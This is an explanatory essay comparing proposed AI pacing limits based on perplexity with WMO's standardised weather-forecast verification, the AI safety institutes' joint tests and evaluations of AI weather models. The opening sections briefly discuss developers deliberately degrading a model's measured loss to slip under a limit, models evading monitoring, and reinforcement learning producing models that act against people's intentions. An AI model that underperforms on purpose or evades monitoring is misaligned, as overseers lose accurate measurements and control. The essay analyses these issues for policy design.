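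Pachocki argues that surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction, so perplexity can warn of abilities that nobody yet knows how to test for. He expects more new abilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. According to the text reproduced in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements". They would not cross the first limit until they had met a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman took up the idea at the end of the month.

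Companies would first have to agree on the units. Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's, so each token is easier to predict. If two models have the same total penalty of 900 on a passage, but one divides it into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,800, their log-perplexities are 0.69 and 0.50, although they predict the passage equally well. Dividing by the number of characters instead would solve this, and several people at OpenAI replied that such an adjustment was easy. Choosing a shared set of text that no company has trained on is probably harder, but Larsen, Lifland and Westover think a third party could manage it (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026).

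### Anthropic's reply

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own curve and called loss "an excellent research tool", but he saw three drawbacks to using it to set a limit.

The first problem with a limit on loss is that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a combined measure of capability and o3 scored 149 (Lorica, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, 2026). GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, according to a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article (凤凰网科技, *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应*, 2026). A limit on loss could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing o3, the more capable model.

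Ivanov estimates this gap in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability rose 52% as fast as it did among the best open-weight models overall, with a range of 35% to 75%. If that held for the leading companies, a cap on perplexity would at most roughly halve the speed of progress. It might slow progress less than that, because companies would put more effort into whatever the cap didn't cover.

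The second drawback Kaplan gives is that developers could easily make their loss look worse without weakening the model. The logarithmic score is proper, but that only protects it against people who want a good score. A developer close to the limit would want a bad one, and could get it by predicting badly on purpose. Larsen and colleagues imagine a model that gives the letter Z a probability of zero. Its perplexity would become infinite as soon as a Z appeared, but it would still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick, but detecting subtler ones might require reading the training code and data, and it won't always be clear whether an unusual training method is a trick.

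Third, a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has evidence that faulty reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

Anthropic competes with OpenAI and has an interest in which measure the industry adopts, but these are strong objections to a limit based on perplexity alone. They are weaker against the proposal by Pachocki, who mentions "other measurements" and acknowledges that perplexity misses progress outside pretraining. Kaplan would add measures of a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. These are closer to the actual danger but harder to define. Larsen and colleagues think a perplexity limit would do some good even as proposed, provided a reasonable third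 party judged compliance, though Pachocki did not say who would judge it.

### When a number stops measuring what it was chosen for

OpenAI's past figures are probably trustworthy as a record of pretraining, because no limit depended on them when OpenAI trained those models. Future figures would be less trustworthy if a limit depended on them. Even the past figures are a poor measure of overall progress. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that perplexity hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, while the models became far more capable. This happened because the companies had found another way to improve their models, not because anyone had manipulated the figures.

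A second measure often reveals this sort of change. Capability scores show changes that loss did not, just as the better false alarm ratio has to be read alongside the fall in tornado detection. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers three more measures that could serve this purpose: how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic chose these measures itself but plans to let outside evaluators monitor them.

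Some scores become less useful as models approach the highest score the test allows. MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, was a standard measure for years. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 86.4% in 2023 and GPT-4.1 90.2% in 2025, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%, and companies have stopped reporting their MMLU scores.

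Perplexity has a limit of this kind too, since no model can predict everything that people will write. Pachocki lists not knowing where that limit is as one of the difficulties of his proposal. If the curve flattened, it would be hard to tell whether OpenAI's models had stopped improving or were already predicting the text nearly as well as possible.

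## Exchanging standard scores between countries

OpenAI's and Anthropic's perplexity figures are hard to compare because the two companies split text into tokens differently. Weather centres had a similar problem. The centres that run global forecasting models, such as ECMWF, the Met Office and the Japan Meteorological Agency, regularly exchange a standard set of scores through WMO, but they used to calculate them in slightly different ways.

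*The importance of standardised verification procedures* (Richardson and Mittermaier, 2011) reports that a WMO group reviewed the centres' methods and found that they differed. All the centres were supposed to check their forecasts against the same list of weather-balloon stations, but some used old lists, and each discarded different observations as faulty. They converted their forecasts to the shared grid by different methods. They also used different climatologies, which could greatly change one of the main scores. In June 2011 WMO's congress approved a stricter procedure.

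### The procedure approved in 2011

Each centre still calculates its own scores, but WMO's *Standardized Verification of Deterministic NWP Products* (2012) specifies how. (NWP, or numerical weather prediction, is forecasting by computer model, and deterministic forecasts are single forecasts without probabilities.) Each centre scores its forecasts of pressure, temperature, wind and humidity at set levels of the atmosphere, at 12-hour intervals up to the end of the forecast. It does this for nine areas, including the tropics and the two polar regions.

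The centre compares these forecasts with two records of what happened. One is its own analysis, which depends partly on its forecasting model. The other is the set of measurements from a common list of radiosondes, the instruments that weather balloons carry.

To compare its forecasts with the analysis, every centre puts them on a grid with points 1.5 degrees apart, or about 170 km at the equator. The old grid had points 2.5 degrees apart. WMO chose 1.5 degrees rather than a finer spacing so that the grid would suit models of varying detail and allow comparisons with older, coarser forecasts.

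When centres convert a forecast to this grid, they must not smooth it more than the grid requires, because smoothing can improve a score without improving the forecast. Suppose a forecast puts a storm with pressure 10 units below normal one grid point away from where it occurred. The forecast is wrong by 10 at both points, so its squared errors add up to 200. A forecast with no storm is wrong by 10 at only one point, so its squared errors add up to 100. WMO also recommends, but does not require, scores that measure how much the forecasts vary from place to place, which would reveal excessive smoothing.

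### Root-mean-square error and anomaly correlation

Root-mean-square error (RMSE) is one of the mandatory scores. It gives the typical size of the errors, in degrees for temperature, and counts large errors more heavily than small ones:

RMSE = √( Σ w(f − v)² ÷ Σ w )

Here f is the forecast at a grid point and v is the value in the analysis. The weight w gets smaller towards the poles, where the grid points are closer together, so that each part of the earth's surface counts about equally.

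WMO prescribes how centres average RMSE over a month. They must average the squares of the daily values and then take the square root. If the RMSE is 1 degree on one day and 3 degrees on the next, the squares average 5 and the result is 2.24 degrees, whereas a simple average would give 2.

Anomaly correlation, another mandatory score, measures whether a forecast puts unusual weather in the right places. An anomaly is the difference between a value and the climatology c for that place and date. Let F be the forecast anomaly, f − c, and V the actual anomaly, v − c, each after subtracting its average over the whole area. Then

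r = Σ wFV ÷ √( Σ wF² × Σ wV² )

A score of 1 means the forecast has exactly the right pattern of anomalies, though they may all be too strong or too weak.

This invented example gives temperatures for four equally weighted places:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 12° | 11° | 15° | 14° |
| Actual | 11° | 10° | 16° | 15° |
| Recent climatology | 10° | 12° | 14° | 16° |
| Older climatology | 8° | 14° | 12° | 18° |

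The RMSE is 1 degree whichever climatology the centre uses, because its formula does not include c. With the recent climatology, the forecast anomalies are +2, −1, +1 and −2 and the actual ones are +1, −2, +2 and −1, so the correlation is 8 ÷ 10, or 0.80. With the older climatology, the forecast anomalies are +4, −3, +3 and −4 and the actual ones are +3, −4, +4 and −3, so the correlation is 48 ÷ 50, or 0.96.

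The older climatology is too cold for A and C and too warm for B and D, so the forecast and the actual weather both differ from it in the same way. This raises the correlation even though the forecast has not improved. ECMWF's headline lead time depends on this correlation, so a centre with out-of-date averages could seem to forecast further ahead than others. All centres now have to use the same daily climatology, which originally came from ERA-Interim, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather.

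### The lead centre's duties

The 2011 congress also made ECMWF the lead centre for these scores. WMO's *Coordination Group on Forecast Verification Final Report* (2012) contains a draft list of the duties. The lead centre must:

- let centres deposit their scores automatically, which they do every month, and keep an archive;
- contact a centre if its scores are missing or look suspect;
- ask each centre once a year how it has implemented the procedure and what it has changed in its model;
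- supply the common climatology and the list of observations;
- publish up-to-date charts of the results, with the documentation.

It also calculates confidence intervals from the daily scores, so that readers can tell whether a small lead is likely to be luck.

Centres were slow to adopt the procedure. In May 2012, only one of 14 centres, ECMWF, was routinely producing the new scores in the new format. Nine others had given a date later that year. The entries for the Chinese, German, Brazilian and US Navy centres were blank.

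The new scores were still not perfectly comparable. If a centre's model is consistently too warm, its analysis may be slightly too warm as well, and comparing its forecasts with that analysis will hide part of the error. Richardson and Mittermaier listed moving away from centres' own analyses as a future aim. Centres also screen the balloon readings for large errors, so they do not all use the same ones. The WMO group saw no simple way to exclude bad readings while guaranteeing that everyone used the same observations.

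### Submitting scores or submitting forecasts

For ocean waves, centres send their forecasts to ECMWF, which calculates the scores. Haiden, Ben Bouallègue and colleagues report in *WMO Lead Centre for Wave Forecast Verification established at ECMWF* that 14 centres were doing this in October 2019 and four more were preparing to.

| | Standard weather fields | Ocean waves |
|---|---|---|
| What centres send | Monthly scores | Forecasts, up to four times a day |
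| Who calculates the scores | Each centre | ECMWF |
| Observations | Own analysis and a common list of radiosondes | About 400 buoys and platforms |
| How to add a new score | Every centre changes its software | ECMWF applies it to the forecasts it holds |

The wave scores are easier to trust because ECMWF calculates them all with the same program and the same buoys. No centre can use an old list of stations or overstate its score. To cheat, a centre would have to send ECMWF different forecasts from the ones it issued, and anyone who received both might notice.

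The arrangement is also more flexible. Haiden and colleagues wanted to try observations from drifting buoys, and could do so without asking the centres for anything new. If somebody found a mistake in a score, ECMWF could recalculate the score from the archive.

The main drawback is the amount of work for the lead centre, ECMWF. It had to help centres convert their forecasts to a common format, and its staff were still dealing with 10 to 15 data problems a month, mostly incomplete or corrupted files. Haiden and colleagues wrote that this number had to fall for the lead centre to keep going in the longer term. A mistake at ECMWF, such as accepting readings from a faulty buoy, would also affect every centre's score.

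WMO has used both methods for surface weather. By 2012 the Japanese, American and British centres were sending ECMWF their global rainfall forecasts to score. In October 2014, WMO experts agreed on a draft under which centres would calculate their own surface scores. According to ECMWF, the data format labels each score with its station, so the lead centre should at least be able to exclude a bad station from every centre's scores. Having centres submit their forecasts still seems better where the lead centre has the resources to score them.

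### ECMWF as competitor and lead centre

ECMWF competes with the centres whose scores it publishes, and it has a lot of influence over the system. It supplied the common climatology. ECMWF's *Working with the WMO* says ECMWF is also the lead centre for monitoring upper-air observations, so it probably keeps the list of balloon stations. In 2012 one of its employees chaired the group that was to monitor compliance.

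For standard weather fields, this conflict of interest is fairly harmless. Other centres calculate their own scores and would notice if ECMWF published different ones. The formulas are public, and staff from the Canadian, Japanese and British centres sat on the same WMO group. ECMWF has more discretion over wave scores, because it selects the buoys and checks their data. But a centre that doubts its score can still compare its own forecasts with any buoy readings it can get.

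In its performance report for 2025, ECMWF claims a clear lead in forecasting the upper air but acknowledges that some centres have overtaken it on surface weather, especially at shorter ranges.

### Why centres take part

According to ECMWF's *WMO Lead Centre for Deterministic Forecast Verification*, the exchange helps centres compare and improve their forecasts and gives working forecasters consistent information about those forecasts. Haiden and colleagues say that the wave comparisons immediately show where ECMWF's forecasts are weaker than other centres'. Those centres can use the published results to find where their own forecasts are weaker.

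The centres also depend on each other for data, because nobody can forecast the whole world's weather from one country's instruments. ECMWF says that all its computer forecasting relies on the global exchange of observations through WMO. Exchanging scores is a small addition to the data the centres already need to share.

Centres also face no penalty for a bad score. The draft duties name the bodies that monitor compliance and receive reports about it, but they set no penalties. This gives centres less reason to hide poor results, but it also leaves WMO with little power over a centre that does not cooperate. An older version of WMO's manual, *Data-Processing and Forecasting Aspects*, says only that members "should ensure" that their centres perform their functions. The 2012 group could "encourage" more centres to send rainfall forecasts, and the lead centre can query a suspect score, but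 neither could make a centre hand over the forecasts behind it.

### The network of government AI institutes

Ten governments have begun something similar for AI. Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States set up the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. In December 2025 the UK government announced in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* that the network had become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), with Britain as coordinator.

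The network has published three joint tests:

| Date | Subject | Models | Who ran them |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | School maths, reading, general knowledge in 14 languages | Llama 3.1 405B | US, UK, Singapore |
| February 2025 | Safeguards in ten languages | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Singapore, with checks by Australia and Japan |
| July 2025 | Agents: fraud, data leaks and cyberattacks | Not named | Singapore, UK, Australia and the EU, with variations by France and South Korea |

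The United States did not take part in the July 2025 test. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues looked for a later published exercise and found none (*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, 2026).

The 2024 test had the same problem as the old weather scores. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports that three institutes gave one model the same school maths problems. The model scored 96.4% in the American institute's test, 94.8% in the British one and 89.9% in the Singaporean one. After the institutes exchanged code and logs, they found that their software differed in how it extracted the final answer and how much text it let the model write. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

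They also got different scores on a reading test: 82.7 for the American team, 77.5 for Singapore's and 73.3 for Britain's. The American team had told the model to reason step by step and had spent more time improving the instructions, so the difference was not due to a fault. The American score is a better guide to what a skilled user could get from the model, while the other two may be closer to what an ordinary user would get.

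### Shared scoring and shared settings

In the February 2025 test, Singapore ran the models centrally and used another AI model to judge the answers. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) compared the judge's verdicts with those of human reviewers. The judge applied the same rule to every language, but less reliably in some than in others. It disagreed with the reviewers on 18.9% of answers in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu, and on more than 5% in six of the ten languages. Often the tested model gave a warning and then some harmful information, and the judge accepted the answer because of the warning.

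The judges did worse on agents in July 2025, when two judge models disagreed with people about 23% and 28% of the time, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. Adan and colleagues note that the judging was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya's institute wrote new fraud tasks and checked the Kiswahili answers. Singapore ran those tasks and supplied the scoring tools, so the people best placed to notice scoring errors in Kiswahili had little control over the tools that made them.

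The British, Australian and EU institutes began their cyber tests with identical settings, including a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and then varied them. In 2025, doubling the limit produced almost no extra successes, but a tenfold increase helped considerably in the British institute's later cyber tests. The models and tasks were different, but a standard limit based on the 2025 result could easily have made later models look weaker than they were. An AI lead centre would probably have to revise its standard settings much more often than WMO changes its grid.

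In July 2026 the network published its first guidance, NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026). It says that evaluators should always score answers in the same way, but that how strictly they standardise instructions and settings should depend on the test's purpose. This is a sensible response to both disagreements from 2024, because the maths scores needed a common method of extracting answers and the reading scores needed a clear statement of what each team meant to measure.

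The guidance leaves out tests of agents and safeguards, which are the subjects of the network's two most recent joint tests. It also leaves out how to interpret results. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists other matters that members had not settled by February 2026:

- how much evaluators should publish;
- how flexible a standard report should be;
- whether every test needs a theory of how the thing it measures could cause harm;
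- how to test a whole AI system instead of only the model inside it.

UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the network will next work on guidance, with particular attention to agents.

The network does not publish a regular comparison of models, and its joint tests were not meant to provide one. Vij and colleagues name the two models they tested but do not say which result belongs to which model. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) write in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* that test results were "not the primary focus" because the methods were so new. That was reasonable in 2025, but the institutes have worked on common methods without yet producing anything like WMO's monthly scores.

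### What an AI lead centre would collect

The simplest AI lead centre would collect scores from each institute, along with the exact model version, the harness, the instructions, the limits on text and attempts, and the scoring method. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) provides a common format for such records. It includes who ran a test, the settings they used and how they calculated the result, and can also store the answers to individual questions.

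The lead centre could also collect the models' full answers and score them itself, as the wave system does. In 2024 this would have corrected the errors in picking out final answers, but not the effect of different text limits, because nobody can score an answer if the institute cut the model off before reaching it. A wave forecast is complete when ECMWF receives it, whereas an AI model's answer depends on how the evaluator ran the model. The lead centre would therefore have to run some tests itself or ask a second institute to repeat them, as Australia and Japan did for two languages.

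It would help if every institute also ran each new test on a few fixed open-weight models. If two institutes got different scores for the same model, they would know before arguing about a new model that their methods differed. The fixed models would be a rough equivalent of WMO's common climatology.

To check whether test results predict what models do in use, the lead centre would also need records of incidents.

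### What secrecy and competition would block

WMO can safely publish the list of balloon stations used for scoring, because a forecasting centre can't do much with it except make better forecasts for those places. But an AI developer who knows the test questions can train a model on them. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), therefore proposes keeping a large part of each test private. It also advises against publishing questions about weapons or cyberattacks, or methods of getting around a model's safeguards.

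The department suggests giving more detail to trusted bodies, such as the network's members, than to the public. A lead centre could then hold the full records and publish only the totals. But outsiders could no longer recalculate the scores, and each government would have to trust the host country with its most sensitive tests. Some governments would probably refuse, since an intelligence agency could also use a method for getting around a model's safeguards.

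Competition would be a bigger obstacle to exchanging scores for AI models than it is for weather forecasts. Most global weather centres are public bodies, although companies now build weather models too, and a centre loses few customers over a poor score for its wave forecasts. An official ranking of AI models could affect billions of dollars in sales. Developers also control access to their closed models and could refuse to take part.

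NIST (2026) said in February that the American institute would "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. A lead centre in the United States would be comparing American companies' models with foreign ones, a more serious conflict of interest than ECMWF's. China's weather service is on WMO's list of centres, but China does not belong to the AI network, so some of the most important developers are outside the network members' jurisdiction.

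AI institutes also depend on each other much less than weather services do. A weather centre could hardly forecast beyond a day or two without foreign observations. The closest equivalent for AI institutes is help with languages. Singapore needed Kenyans to check answers in Kiswahili and Canadians to check them in Farsi, but an institute that left the network could still test models in its own languages.

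These obstacles are smallest for open-weight models and harmless questions, where the institutes could freely exchange complete answers. But that exchange would leave out the strongest models, which are closed, and the dangerous abilities that governments most want to measure.

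## Testing AI weather models built by companies

Public weather services built most of the models in WMO's exchange of scores. Since 2022, companies have released AI weather models, such as Huawei's Pangu-Weather and Google DeepMind's GraphCast, that often forecast better than the public services' models. Weather institutions have had to work out how to judge the companies' models. Ordinary forecasting models calculate the movement of air from the laws of physics. The AI models learn from decades of past weather to predict how the atmosphere will change over a few hours, and repeat that step to forecast days ahead. GraphCast takes about a minute to produce a forecast on a single specialised chip.

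The first results came from the developers. Messori, Lau and colleagues report in *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026) that GraphCast was more accurate than HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast, on 90% of 1,380 measures. GenCast, a later Google DeepMind model, produces an ensemble, which is a set of different forecasts for the same day whose spread gives probabilities. It beat ECMWF's ensemble on 97.2% of 1,320 measures.

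### A shared benchmark

*WeatherBench 2* (Rasp, Hoyer and colleagues, 2023) sets out a common test for AI weather models. The team, from Google and ECMWF, published past weather data, forecasts from several models and the scoring code. They largely followed WMO's procedure, including its 1.5-degree grid, and tested every model on weather from 2020.

Google therefore helped write the test used to evaluate its own models. As a lead centre, ECMWF has a similar conflict of interest, but openness makes both conflicts fairly harmless. Most of the criticisms below come from outsiders who reanalysed forecasts from the WeatherBench 2 archive.

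The early comparisons favoured the AI models in one way. Most of these models started their forecasts from ERA5, ECMWF's reanalysis, which reconstructs past weather by combining observations with a forecasting model. ERA5's estimate of the weather at midnight draws on observations made up to nine hours later, while a real forecast can use only those made up to about three hours later. GraphCast's errors differed by up to 5% depending on which of these two limits applied to its starting conditions.

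### Running the models side by side

Zied Ben Bouallègue and colleagues at ECMWF removed this advantage by starting Pangu-Weather from the same conditions as ECMWF's own model. According to Messori and colleagues, the two models were about equally good at forecasting extreme winter cold in Europe, and Pangu-Weather was better at forecasting moderately high summer temperatures.

ECMWF has since built its own AI model, AIFS, and runs it every day alongside the physics-based one. It scores both against analyses and observations. Magnusson (2025), in *Machine Learning in NWP*, gives the example of Storm Éowyn in January 2025. Two days ahead, AIFS was better at placing the strongest winds, but it put them at 33 metres per second instead of 46. ECMWF also keeps a public list of known faults in AIFS, as it does for its physics-based model. Magnusson's examples include snowfall that should not have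 been there.

Real-time comparisons are harder to dispute, because nobody can adjust a model to weather that hasn't happened. One example is the National Hurricane Center's comparison of its 2025 track forecasts with those of a Google DeepMind model. The same year, ECMWF ran a real-time competition for forecasts several weeks ahead. The winner was a hybrid that statistically corrected the output of both ECMWF's physics-based model and AIFS. It beat six national and international centres, as well as AIFS itself.

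### The October 2025 workshop

More than 200 experts met in Montreal and online on 22 and 23 October 2025 to discuss how to verify AI forecasts. One aim was to inform a revision of WMO's standard procedure, according to Environment and Climate Change Canada's *Verification of AI models in Operational Centers* (2025).

The experts' main conclusion was that AI had changed the role of verification scores, according to WMO's *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence Weather Prediction* (2025). Meteorologists used to calculate scores after a forecast, but many AI developers also use them to train models, so the choice of score affects how a model behaves. Training with some scores makes forecasts too smooth, and training with others makes models predict too much rain. They asked for fair and transparent scores, and for practical tools that detect unrealistic forecasts.

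They also drew up a plan for evaluating AI and physics-based models on one shared set of forecasts. *WP-MIP* (McTaggart-Cowan, Magnusson and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting archive, which by July 2026 held 42 sets of forecasts covering 122 start dates in 2024. Some sets start from each centre's own estimate of the weather and others from ECMWF's, which helps to separate the effect of the model from the effect of the starting conditions. The evaluators score every forecast against analyses from five centres, so no model has the advantage of being scored only against its own centre's analysis. All 11 contributing institutions are public bodies. The organisers would welcome forecasts from companies, but they can't make companies take part.

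### How smoothing improves a score

Suppose a storm will hit one of two towns, A or B, with equal probability. The wind will reach 30 metres per second in the town it hits and 10 in the other. The table shows the squared errors for both towns added together:

| Forecast | Storm hits A | Storm hits B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 in A, 10 in B | 0 | 800 | 400 |
| 20 in both | 200 | 200 | 200 |
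| 10 in both | 400 | 400 | 400 |

The smoothed forecast of 20 in both towns is certain to be wrong in each, and it warns neither town of a 30-metre-per-second wind. But its average squared error is half that of a forecast that places the strong wind in one town. A model trained to minimise squared error will therefore learn to smooth, and to smooth more at longer lead times, when there is more uncertainty.

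This resembles hedging, because the forecast map shows weather that nobody should expect to see. But 20 is the right answer for someone who wants the average of the possible outcomes. The mistake is to read that average as the weather to expect.

The smoothing is easy to find in real forecasts. In the comparison by McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues, the Chinese weather service's AI model had the lowest temperature errors beyond seven days because it suppressed unpredictable detail. All the AI models had too little energy in patterns smaller than about 2,000 km, and the Chinese model's winds had too little even in patterns about 8,000 km across. Hybrid models, which steer a physics-based model towards an AI forecast, were more realistic because they restored much of the missing detail, but their temperature errors were 0.1 to 0.2 degrees larger than those of the AI models that guided them.

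### Telling forecasters the score in advance

Now suppose the storm has a 70% chance of hitting town A. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 24 in A and 16 in B, while the one with the lowest expected absolute error is 30 in A and 10 in B. Two forecasters with the same knowledge should therefore publish different numbers if they expect to be scored by different measures.

For this reason, the meteorologists Murphy and Daan argued in 1985 that anyone who asks for a single number should first tell forecasters either the score or the target, such as the average. Gneiting, Biegert and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output*, illustrate the point with 10,000 simulated cases. The forecasters below all have the same information (lower scores are better):

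| What the forecaster reports | Root-mean-square error | Average absolute error | Score for the 90% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average | 7.58 | 5.09 | 2.58 |
| The median | 7.75 | 5.00 | 3.08 |
| The level with a 90% chance of not being exceeded | 12.46 | 9.79 | 1.43 |

Each forecast wins on the score that matches it, so someone who chooses the score afterwards can choose the winner.

Announcing the score still leaves a contest between AI and physics-based models unfair, because an AI developer can train a model on that score, while a physics-based model has to follow the same equations whatever the score is. Gneiting and colleagues still think announcing the score is generally better, but they looked for another method for cases where it gives some competitors an advantage.

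### The probabilistic comparison

The potential continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) method converts every model's forecasts into probabilities in the same way before scoring them. For each model and place, it finds the probabilities that best fit what happened after each forecast value. The only restriction is that a higher forecast can't imply lower values. It then scores these probabilities with the CRPS, a proper score that adds up Brier scores over every possible threshold.

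In the example with equal chances, smoothing no longer makes any difference. The wind turns out to be 30 half the time and 10 half the time, whether the smoothed forecast says 20 or a forecaster who guesses a town says 30 or 10. Both forecasts contain the same information and get the same score. In the simulation, all three kinds of forecast score 3.52.

Gneiting and colleagues applied the method to GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and HRES, starting all three from ECMWF's operational analysis. GraphCast was best for surface pressure, temperature and wind at every lead time from one to ten days. Pangu-Weather generally beat HRES for pressure and wind but lost to it for temperature. GraphCast's results are good evidence that its lead did not come only from smoothing.

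The method fits the probabilities to the same outcomes it uses for scoring, which makes all the models look slightly better than they are. It also scores one weather variable at one place at a time, so it would not detect a forecast whose winds and pressures were physically impossible together.

### Test years the model has already seen

An AI model can also score well because its training data included the answers. Most of the early models were trained on ERA5 data for 1979 to 2017 or a little later. *Evaluating Dynamical Fidelity through Predictive Structure in Physical Representations* (2026) compares three models on 772 start dates, 648 of which fall within the period that all three were trained on. The paper acknowledges this and says it was not meant to measure general forecast skill, but its absolute scores could easily mislead a reader who missed the warning.

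Overlap between training and test data is harder to notice when developers fine-tune a model on later data. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) tests ten models on 30 dates from 2021 to 2024 and states that all the dates come after the models' training. But its table shows that Aurora's developers fine-tuned that model on data up to 2021. The table gives 2022 as Aurora's first clean test year.

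A developer who tries ten designs and keeps the one that does best on the test year has also used the test data to develop the model, even if none of the ten was trained on that year. *Can we create a 'race to the top' for weather forecasts* (2026) therefore asks developers to disclose any model selection based on test data. It adds that weather centres traditionally avoided this problem by finishing a model before evaluating it in real time, which worked much like preregistration.

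An AI weather model can be tested fairly only on years it was not trained on, and there are few of these. The Indian monsoon arrives once a year, so the years from 2019 to 2024, which most models were not trained on, contain only six arrivals. *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (2026) adds the years 1965 to 1978, which are earlier than most models' training data. But forecasts for those years start from poorer data, because there were few satellite observations.

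Organisers can also set the training and test dates themselves. *AIMIP Phase 1* (2026) allows models to train only on data from 1979 to 2014 and reserves the next ten years for testing. *ClimateBench v2.0* (2026) requires participants to declare their training data and attest that they did not use the reserved data. Fixed dates make it easier to compare methods, but developers have to train a special version of their model, which may differ from the one people use. McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues use 2024 as their test year. They expect new models to train on data from that year and have not decided what to do when that happens.

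### Reanalysis or station readings

Most global studies score AI models against ERA5, the reanalysis the models were trained on. Scoring them against ECMWF's operational analysis may favour ECMWF's model instead.

*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of reference data matters. It compares four AI ensembles with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on temperatures over land in 2022. When checked against ERA5, all four AI ensembles did better. When checked against ECMWF's operational analysis, the three that had learned only from ERA5 had two-day errors 43% to 61% larger than those of ECMWF's ensemble. The fourth, Google's WeatherNext 2, had errors 31% smaller, but its developers had fine-tuned it on that analysis.

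Station readings are a more independent check, although stations are unevenly spread and both analyses use their data. Messori and colleagues cite a Californian study in which AI models forecast winds at weather stations about as well as two global physics-based models, but clearly less well than a detailed regional one. They recommend using station readings for such comparisons.

### Record-breaking weather

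The sharpest disagreement is over weather more extreme than anything in the training data. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records in ERA5 for 2020. They counted a value as a record if it was beyond anything in the same calendar month and grid cell from 1979 to 2017, so a single heatwave can produce thousands.

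GraphCast and another AI model, FuXi, beat HRES on ordinary temperatures at most lead times. But on record-breaking weather, HRES had smaller errors than GraphCast, FuXi and Pangu-Weather at almost every lead time. The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they were, and their errors were larger when the weather broke a record by more. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models have a structural problem with unprecedented weather.

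Part of this pattern would appear even if the models had no such problem. In the example of the two towns, someone who looks only at the town the storm hit will always find the smoothed forecast 10 metres per second too low, although it is the best possible estimate of the average. This is the forecaster's dilemma again. Zhang and colleagues knew of it and also checked the cases in which a model had forecast a record. HRES still did better, but they were comparing models trained to predict averages with a model that predicts one possible course of the weather.

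Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, avoided that mismatch by comparing ensembles. They studied heat records over land in 2022 and scored all forecasts against ECMWF's operational analysis:

| Ensemble | Records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble | Improvement in Brier score for records, three days ahead |
|---|---|---|
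| ECMWF, physics-based | 39–45% | (baseline) |
| ECMWF, with a statistical correction | 9–16% | 14% |
| GenCast | 11–21% | 21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | 24% |

A standard correction removed most of the physics-based ensemble's complete misses, but the AI ensembles still had better Brier scores. Their advantage at three days was smaller when measured against readings from 5,778 weather stations, at 10% for WeatherNext 2 and 7% for GenCast. The dataset used as truth also affected which events counted as records. ERA5 had 622,799 record cases that year and the operational analysis had 795,818, but only 317,268 cases appeared in both.

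Van Velthoven and colleagues also found that AI ensembles did better on heat and cold records, with more mixed results for wind. But when they broke down the scores, they found that about 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement on heat records two days ahead came from occasions when no record occurred. The model was better at avoiding false alarms but hardly any better at forecasting the records that did occur.

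These studies suggest that people should not take an AI model's single forecast of record heat at face value, but they do not show that AI models are generally unable to forecast records. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) applied a version of the potential CRPS that concentrates on extremes and found that in most settings GraphCast and FuXi gave more useful information than HRES, even for records. Two researchers from the April study told Physics World (2026) that they suspected probabilistic models would have similar limits. The October results are evidence against that for heat, but the main ensemble comparisons in both October studies cover only 2022, and the most extreme group of heat records in *Beyond the record* has only 28 cases.

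### What remains unresolved

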